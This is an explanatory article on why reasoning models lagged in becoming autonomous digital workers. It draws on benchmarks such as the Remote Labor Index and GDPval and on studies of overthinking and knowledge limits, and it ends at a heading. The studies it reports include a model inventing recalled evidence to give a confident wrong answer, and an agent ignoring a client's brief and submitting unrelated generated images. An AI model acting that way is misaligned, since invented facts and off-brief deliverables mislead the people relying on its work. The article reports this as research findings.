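# Why better reasoning did not by itself make AI systems autonomous workers

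## Deliberation in language models and what it was expected to bring

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Deliberation is the computation that the model uses for intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Models of this type, called reasoning models, soon raised the best exam scores in mathematics, science and programming by wide margins. Some prominent people in the industry expected autonomous digital workers to follow quickly, meaning systems that could take a computer-based job from instruction to finished result without human help. The ability to work this way improved later than the exam scores, and by less.

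The gap between better reasoning and autonomous work bears on a wider argument about whether AI progresses gradually or in jumps. If useful work needs many skills at once, a large gain in one of them shows up only partly in finished work, and progress looks gradual. But if otherwise capable systems lack only one ingredient, adding it could bring an abrupt jump.

### System 1 and System 2

AI researchers often describe the change using two terms from psychology, System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and associative, as when a person recognises a face. System 2 is slow, effortful and sequential, as when someone multiplies two long numbers on paper. *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022) traces the distinction to work by Keith Stanovich and Richard West in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made it famous. By the late 2010s neural networks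 were good at System 1 tasks, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, was among those looking for a way to build System 2.

A language model produces each token with a single one-way pass through its network, which *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) likens to System 1. When the model writes out its steps, later steps can build on the text of earlier ones, and the process starts to resemble System 2. But the same paper found that on trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, stronger models increasingly avoided the trap without writing out any steps, so better intuition can sometimes do what seemed to require deliberation.

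Writers do not use the labels "System 1" and "System 2" consistently. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) classes o1, its successor o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as System 2, unlike ordinary chat models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls GPT-4 and its contemporaries "quintessential System 2 machines" because he is interested in much faster programs that only classify or rank. Even when applied to the human mind, the two systems are figurative, and *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes each as a "fictitious agent". The analogy does distinguish a quick answer from one that has been worked out. But it gives no reason to think that a model that reasons longer can do everything a careful person can, because the person also has years of experience in the job and remembers what happened last week.

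### How a reasoning model differs from a prompted one

Before o1, users got intermediate reasoning by asking for it. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* dates the "think step by step" trick to a May 2022 paper. The request does not change the model itself. The result, a prompted chain of thought, imitates the worked solutions in the model's training text, both good and bad.

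A reasoning model goes through a further stage of training, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program earns rewards for outcomes and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. OpenAI did not publish the full method for o1, but the general method starts with a problem whose answer is known, such as a competition question with the answer 204. The model writes many chains of reasoning, each ending in a final answer, and a verifier, which may be a few lines of code, compares each answer with 204. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights so that the chains that ended at 204 become more probable and the rest less so. In the simplest version, the aim is to raise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over many problems *x* and attempts *y*, where *r* is 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. Nobody has to demonstrate good reasoning line by line, because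 training reinforces habits that lead to accepted answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists several that o1 acquired, such as correcting its own mistakes, splitting a hard step into easier ones and dropping an approach that does not work.

On the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the trained model spent thinking. The second effect made deliberation look like a resource that an operator could buy to get better answers from the same model.

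All of this depends on the verifier. According to The Decoder's *AI won't become a real coworker until it stops answering*, these models earn a reward only for verifiably correct solutions. AIME answers are easy to check because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that researchers can produce a robust reward signal where checking is easy, which shapes what models become good at. Strategic decisions are hard to score because their effects may take years to appear and nobody can trace them reliably to one choice. Matters of taste are even harder to score.

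OpenAI's results show that a good verifier is also valuable after training. The company entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose which programs to submit, and an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. In that case the contest's graders did the selecting for the model, but few employers will check 10,000 drafts of a piece of work.

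The gains were also uneven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, o1's single-attempt accuracy exceeded GPT-4o's by 33 percentage points in physics and by fewer than 8 in biology. Physics questions may depend more on derivation and biology questions more on recall, which would explain the difference, but OpenAI did not test this. When human raters compared answers to open-ended prompts, they preferred the preview version of o1 by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some plain writing tasks. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but the method remains in use.

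### From answering to working

A model that answers questions can't carry out work until something connects it to the systems where the work is done. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, such as a database query or a mouse click, through a tool, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions.

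Scaffolds improved results before reasoning models existed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited figures on this in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (June 2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software-engineering tasks, on its own, and between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of the coding agent Devin. Part of such a gain may come from deliberation, because a scaffold can have one copy of a model draft a plan and another criticise it. The rest comes from letting the model open files, run code and read error messages.

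An autonomous digital worker is an agent that completes a computer-based job without human help, from the brief to a result that the person who wanted the work accepts. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that evaluation has moved from the quality of an answer to "task closure", meaning that the system brings its environment to the intended final state.

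For example, the sales director of a mid-sized manufacturer might ask an agent to prepare the third-quarter sales report for Thursday's board meeting, a job that many offices do every quarter. The orders are in a sales database, the finance department keeps refunds in a separate spreadsheet, and the German office reports in euros.

The agent has to settle what the request means, including whether "sales" covers orders placed or only goods invoiced. It has to find the three sources, get permission to open them, and learn what staff know but the files do not show, for instance that two regions merged in August. Then it extracts the figures, converts the euros, subtracts the refunds and reconciles the total with the finance department's ledger. If the German file is missing, it must notice and ask for it. It writes the commentary, draws the charts in the company's usual format, and checks the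 report for mistakes before sending it. Over several hours it must remember which version of the spreadsheet it used and why. The director may have questions or want a table redone, and the job ends when she presents the report to the board.

Only the calculations in the middle look much like an exam question.

### What people expected to follow

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale for measuring progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to PYMNTS, a business news site summarising the same report, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI placed itself at the first level and thought the second was close.

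The scale placed agents after reasoning but did not specify how soon they would follow. A week after the release of o1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in San Francisco that the exciting thing about level two is that "it enables level three relatively quickly" (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024). This is the plainest statement of the view that reasoning would lead to agents. The company's technical announcement was more modest, predicting new uses "in science, coding, math, and related fields" but making no forecast about jobs.

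On 6 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that the year might see the first AI agents "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Five weeks later he gave a more guarded picture of a future software-engineering agent. It would handle tasks up to a couple of days long, but with "lots of human supervision and direction", and would be surprisingly bad at some things. Such an agent would be useful but not autonomous. By June 2025 Altman held that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived, and he pointed to programming. A year after the original forecast, the computer scientist Cal Newport reached the opposite verdict in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* He recalled that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had also promised a ChatGPT that would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. Both verdicts are impressions,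 and tests on paid freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, provide firmer evidence.

Aschenbrenner had predicted a more capable system, but at a later date. He expected a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027: an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new employee, messages its colleagues and works independently for weeks to complete a project. Extra thinking was a large part of his argument. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently corresponded to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens would correspond to months. To use that many, a model would need what he called a "System II outer loop", the ability to plan, notice errors and try again. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach it. The release of o1 three months later looked like early support.

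But he never said that reasoning would be enough. He also listed the ability to use a computer as a person does, and onboarding, because GPT-4 was like a smart new hire five minutes into the job who hadn't read the company's documents or met the team. He named the lack of long-term memory as a handicap, thought that somewhat better base models would probably be necessary, and allowed that the whole effort might end in "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He added that computer use and longer thinking would go hand in hand, so each becomes more useful as the other improves.

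So the disappointment of 2025 is stronger evidence against Altman's expectation that agents would soon follow reasoners than against Aschenbrenner's forecast, whose date has not yet passed. Aschenbrenner's optimism was about the remaining obstacles, which he believed were basic handicaps with fairly simple fixes.

### Five things a longer chain of thought may not supply

AISI's interviewees mostly believed that further scaling of language models would be enough to automate most cognitive work, but they also named many limits of current systems. Several of these reappear in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Five bear directly on the sales report. The agent may not know a fact that is in none of the files it has opened, such as the merger of the two regions. It may be unable to tell a correct total from a plausible wrong one, since no answer key exists for this quarter's sales. The job may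 produce more text than fits in the agent's context window, the amount a model can take into account at one time, so that an early decision is no longer included. The brief may leave out a requirement that everyone in the office takes for granted, such as showing the board figures net of refunds. And a small mistake in the first hour, such as a wrong exchange rate, may carry through to every later table and chart. The question for each limit is whether more thinking can supply what is missing or whether it has to come from somewhere else.

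## How much extra thinking improved realistic work

The most direct way to find out what extra thinking adds is to run one model on the same tasks and change only how much it thinks. Most developers of reasoning models offer a setting for this, called reasoning effort, with levels such as "medium", "high" and "max". OpenAI's o1 became more accurate on competition mathematics as its thinking time increased. If thinking could make up for whatever an agent lacks, accuracy on agent tasks should rise in the same way.

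### The same model with more thinking

Extra thinking often did not improve realistic work. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues ran many models through the same agent tests under common conditions, in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. When they raised a model's reasoning effort, its accuracy fell in the majority of runs. It rose in some of the others, so more thinking can help an agent, but a user who pays for it can't count on a better result.

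Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues looked for a cause in *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025). They collected records of agents repairing faults in real software and scored each one for overthinking, which meant reasoning about what would happen when the agent could have run the code to find out. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted. Others issued several commands at once without checking whether the first had worked, or gave up after predicting that a repair would fail. Agents that overthought more solved fewer problems, and reasoning models overthought more than ordinary ones. This correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, since a hard problem could cause both. And o1 solved more problems at high effort than at low effort, though at several times the cost.

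Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), built short puzzles on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer. One puzzle tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant detail as they reasoned for longer. In another test, models predicted students' grades from facts about their habits. With longer reasoning, some models relied less on hours of study, the sensible predictor, and more on weaker ones. Gema and colleagues designed the puzzles to produce this effect, so the results don't show how common it is, but office workers' files also contain a lot of irrelevant material.

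More effort is not always better for newer models either. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, Claude Fable 5 performed best at "high" effort, a setting below "max", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The card originally listed "max" as the best setting, and Anthropic corrected it two days later.

The software around the model, called the harness, can also matter more than the effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results on a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. At "max" effort, with a harness that kept only the notes the model chose to save, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and the run cost $26,000. At "high" effort, with a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000. Effort and harness changed together,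 so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of either one separately, but higher effort can't explain the better score, because that run used the lower setting.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew its tasks from the freelance market, so they were closer to paid work than puzzles or simulated businesses are. The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checking.

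Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, product design, video production, game development and data analysis. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours building a 3D model of earbuds from photographs and making five animations of their features.

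An agent receives the brief and the files, works alone, and hands in a result. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators rate the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead.

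The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything. Evaluators who each accepted 3% of the results at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, completed four, or 1.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. The completed projects were also worth less than average. Manus's six accounted for $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, the accepted work was mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing, and code for interactive charts.

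These totals are too small for the ranking of the agents to mean much, but the evaluators also compared the agents' results in pairs. Newer models generally did better than older ones in these comparisons, even on projects that neither completed. So the agents were improving in ways that a pass-or-fail score did not measure.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem. A single result can have several.

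| Problem | Share of agents' results |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these failures were obvious. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* describes a jewellery project where the agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two newly generated rings, which looked amateurish and did not match each other.

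A person would notice an empty file or an eight-second video on opening it. This suggests that many agents failed more at checking their work than at working out what to do. Mazeika and colleagues also trace many failures to an inability to verify work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and web development. But the four categories describe what was wrong with a result, and the same fault can have different causes. A truncated video may come from a poor plan, a weak video generator, or an agent that ran out of time.

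Agents may have run out of time in the first tests that used the developers' own scaffolds. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that these tests allowed one hour for each project and had little of the relevant software installed. Agents also could not use Photoshop or other standard programs that do not run on Linux. The budget was at most $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

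The scaffold made some difference even within the first tests. GPT-5 completed four projects when it typed instructions and ran code through a command line, and two when it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard, though a gap of two projects is small. The 2025 scores therefore measure models with somewhat poor scaffolds, and a better-equipped agent might have done more without reasoning any better.

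### The rise from 2.5% to 41%

In July 2026 the organisers published results for three newer models in a much better set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had judged the rest. Counting the other 22 as failures would lower the rate to 14.6%. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably completed the set later.

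Almost everything about the test had changed since October. An agent now had up to 24 hours for a project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when the job required one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, which the testers extended so that the models could see the screen and use the mouse. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it. The models also ran at a high reasoning-effort setting.

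Extra thinking was thus one change among many, and the Center for AI Safety did not measure its effect separately. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though the developers had already extended the time limit and installed more software. Those changes alone therefore did not bring the large rise. In July, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code, yet Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Most of that difference presumably comes from the model. But a newer model may also know more, interpret images better and have more practice with tools, so the difference does not measure reasoning alone.

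Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, as it stood in July, has two entries for GPT-5.2 that are the closest thing to a controlled test of effort on these projects. The entry marked "medium" scored 2.50% and the one marked "default" scored 2.08%, a difference of one project. The leaderboard does not define the two settings. If more thinking alone could have made the model a competent freelancer, the difference might have been larger, but one pair of scores near zero is not enough to tell.

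By November the July record was out of date. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports the 10 November ranking, in which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini Argon 4 with 17.1%.

The Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months. That is about right on average, but the rise was very uneven. The best score went from 2.5% to just over 4% between October 2025 and February 2026, while Fable 5.2 has more than twice the score of Fable 5.1. Welingelichte Kringen points out that a percentage can't keep doubling, and that even the best agent fell short on 58.7% of the projects. The hardest jobs are still those with many files that have to agree with each other, such as building plans or a 3D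 model of a house that must be right from every side. Such inconsistency was already a common fault in 2025.

In late 2026, the best agent completes two in five of the paid freelance projects in the index, so the remaining question is why this success lagged behind better reasoning. Reasoning models already excelled at competition mathematics in September 2024. A year later, with more capable successors available, the best agent still failed on 97.5% of the projects. The large gains came only after further changes to the models and to the conditions in which they worked.

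### Shorter jobs with complete instructions

Models came close to professional standards much sooner on a different collection of work. OpenAI's GDPval, which appeared in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own kind of work, and other experts compared the models' and humans' results without knowing which was which. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a customer quotation from a spreadsheet of prices. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals at launch. OpenAI's models had gone from winning about 10% of comparisons to about 35% within a year.

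That year included the arrival of reasoning models, so longer thinking may well have contributed to the improvement. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result. The experts preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% a tie, so it was at least as good in 74%. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" effort setting, reached 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. OpenAI gives the Pro version more computation for each answer. If that is the main difference between the two, the extra computation mostly turned ties into wins and prevented few losses.

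GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on roughly seven in ten GDPval tasks, but on only about one in forty Remote Labor Index projects. The effort settings and scaffolds differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The tasks also differ in several ways, which Brand and Burnham describe in a comparison that includes a third benchmark, Mercor's APEX-Agents.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
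|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Typical work | 3D models, video, design, audio | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Research and writing in 44 occupations |
| Origin of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts, who aimed to make them hard for models | Experts |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
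| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Task length does not explain the scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did much worse on them than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rate did not fall as the human working time rose. The type of output probably matters more. GDPval mostly calls for documents and spreadsheets, which suit a model that works in text, while the Remote Labor Index favours projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear. Part of the low score on freelance work therefore reflects weakness with images, sound and design software, and has little to do with how well a model plans or reasons.

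In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find what it needs in folders that also hold duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, whereas in GDPval the relevant material comes with the instructions or is available on the web. This difference may partly explain the lower scores on APEX-Agents, although its tasks are also difficult by design, and nobody has separated the two effects. Transformer reports that models did well when they had all the context in front of them, and seemed to do less well in occupations where workers must infer what a client wants.

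A complete brief would remove much of the work from the quarterly sales report. If the report were a GDPval task, it would probably come with the sales data, the refunds and the German figures attached. The instructions would state that "sales" means invoiced goods, that the total should be net of refunds and that two regions merged in August. A current model could probably do the remaining calculations, charts and commentary well, but it would not have to discover the merger, find the missing file or ask the director what she meant.

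Brand and Burnham criticize all three benchmarks on similar grounds. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, whereas people at work usually go back and forth to agree on goals, clarify requirements and respond to comments. The tasks are also separate from any company's policies, processes and strategy. The developers removed private information from the data, which may also have simplified it. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with the client or work in a team, so even a perfect score would not show how well an agent handles such projects.

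For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring systems to be useful assistants more than replacements for whole jobs. A professional would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do. Brand and Burnham compare the three benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow slice of what software engineers do. They made this judgment in February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. The best score later rose to 41%, but their objection still applies because the projects are still self-contained.

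Models have continued to improve on GDPval-style work, sometimes while producing less output. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2 while generating 22% fewer output tokens. This comparison relies on OpenAI's own measurements.

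Models did less well in a test on one organisation's real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch set both the tasks and the standard, and other employers might be easier or harder to satisfy. But Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch's standard even though it completed 41% of the freelance projects, which were self-contained commissions.

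## Knowledge the model does not have

The agent preparing the quarterly sales report may have no way of knowing that two sales regions merged in August. If nothing in the files or the model's training text points to the merger, the agent can't work it out, however long it thinks. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact or combine several facts, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the material it has been given.

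### Why thinking adds no information

Without tools, a chain of thought depends only on the model's weights, the prompt, and the random numbers that the software uses to choose among likely tokens. The weights may hold facts from the training text, and the prompt may hold facts that somebody included. The random numbers can change the answer, but they add no information about the world.

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply it to reasoning models. Suppose that a question *c* asks for the birthday of some obscure person. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while thinking, and *R* its final response. The truth can influence the response by only one route, through the training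 text and into the weights:

*A* → *M* → *T* → *R*

The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures how much learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. The inequality is then

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*)

where "| *c*" means "given the question", so that any clue in the question already counts. In words, the response can't carry more information about the correct answer than the chain of thought does, and the chain of thought can't carry more than the trained model does. Thinking for ten times as long makes *T* longer but leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Sampling many answers and taking a vote doesn't change it either, because every answer comes from the same weights.

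Zhao and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate. If there are *m* equally likely answers, the probability of a wrong response is at least 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*. For a birthday, *m* is 365. If the model learned nothing about this person in training, the mutual information *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) is zero and the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a pure guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. It also assumes that no general pattern favours one answer over another, and many real facts are easier to guess.

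This is consistent with the large gains in mathematics. The answer to a competition problem follows from the problem itself, so the model needs only enough computation to derive it. More computation would not help it find a stranger's birthday, because the question does not contain the information needed to work it out.

### Recalling and combining facts

The inequality limits what a model can get from its weights, but a quick answer often falls well short of the limit. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer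 where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts tested, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not produce directly. So some apparent ignorance is poor recall, which thinking can reduce. But developers are very likely to train on Wikipedia, so the high encoding rate is weak evidence for facts that appear in fewer places, and even weaker for facts that appear in none.

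In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how reasoning helps with simple questions that need no working out. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

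Most of the benefit of reasoning came from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. But the model may invent these facts. When every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, 41.4% of the final answers were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could explain some of this gap, since they could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

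Thinking also lets a model combine facts to answer questions such as which Pink Floyd album came out the year Picasso died. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 on FRAMES, a set of such questions. With minimal thinking, it answered 15% correctly and declined to answer three-quarters. With its "low" thinking setting, it answered 65% correctly.

### What further thinking does to accuracy

That large gain came from the first few hundred tokens of thinking. In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of thinking beyond that point. They gave 14 reasoning models about 2,200 questions from three collections, without search or other tools. They varied the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, and the number of tokens available for thinking for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For smaller open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, they added the word "Wait" each time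 the model was about to stop, up to 12 times.

Most of the models were instructed to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". A grading model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Zhao and colleagues define the hallucination ratio as the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly.

For most models, accuracy did not consistently improve with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting and scored almost the same. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut off their reasoning before it was finished.

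Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini's average reasoning on the SimpleQA question set grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, its hallucination ratio, the share of questions it answered wrongly, rose by more than 15 percentage points from about 41%. GPT-5 mini was given a looser instruction because it refused more than 80% of the questions when told to answer only if sure. But the ratio also rose for GPT-5, o3-mini and the open model gpt-oss-20b, which were all told to answer only if sure.

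More thinking mostly changed how often the models attempted an answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers at high effort, 95% were to questions it had left unanswered at low effort. Grok-3 mini instead made fewer errors with more thinking, but 93% of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA had become "I don't know".

The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows how a guess can turn into a confident answer. The model was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low reasoning effort, it considered several years and gave up. At high effort, it suggested 2005, "recalled" seeing his name on that year's list, imagined an entry on his CV, and answered 2005. The correct year is 1993. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. They also found that on SimpleQA, the eventual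 wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% at high effort. This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and a written chain of thought doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer, but it fits the finding that invented facts lead to wrong conclusions.

### How often current models are wrong

Newer models know more, and some are much better at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

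Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score is 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and doesn't fully answer the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer only 11% of the time. It therefore answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and leaves more than a third without a full answer. Carbon knows somewhat less than Fable 5.1 but misleads its user much less often. In the spring of 2026, the best net score was 33, according to Artificial Analysis, on an older version of the test that was easier for most models.

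More effort makes little difference here too. Fable 5.1 scores 68% for accuracy at "max" and 67% at "xhigh", the setting below. Artificial Analysis reported that, on the version in use in September, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh". These figures compare only the upper settings, so they are consistent with the gain from using a little thinking instead of none.

A model that says it doesn't know is useful to an office because somebody can then find out. But a test question identifies the fact the model needs, while in a real job nobody asks about most of the gaps in its knowledge. The experts AISI interviewed saw confident errors as a sign that models have a poor sense of what they don't know. An agent could decline every question it was unsure of in the Artificial Analysis test and still fail to check whether the sales regions have changed since last quarter.

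### Public facts, private records and unwritten knowledge

The agent preparing the sales report lacks three kinds of knowledge, and each has to come from a different place.

Some of the knowledge a model lacks is public. To convert the German figures, the agent needs the euro exchange rate for the quarter, which is too recent to be in its training data but easy to find online. Deliberation helps the agent decide what to look for and whether a result answers the question. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions that require difficult searches, more thinking helped only when the model could search for new evidence. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage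 points.

Other knowledge, such as the orders and refunds, is in private records that a web search won't find. To read them, the agent needs an account, permission and a connection to each system that holds them. It may work out that a refunds file exists, and even guess its name, but it can't deduce the amounts refunded.

Only the staff know that the two regions merged, and the merger isn't written down anywhere. A thoughtful agent might notice that one region's orders dropped to zero in August while its neighbour's jumped, which would be worth asking about. But the orders would look much the same if a large customer had moved its account or someone had entered orders under the wrong code, and the data alone may not show which of these happened.

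### A trial with experienced programmers

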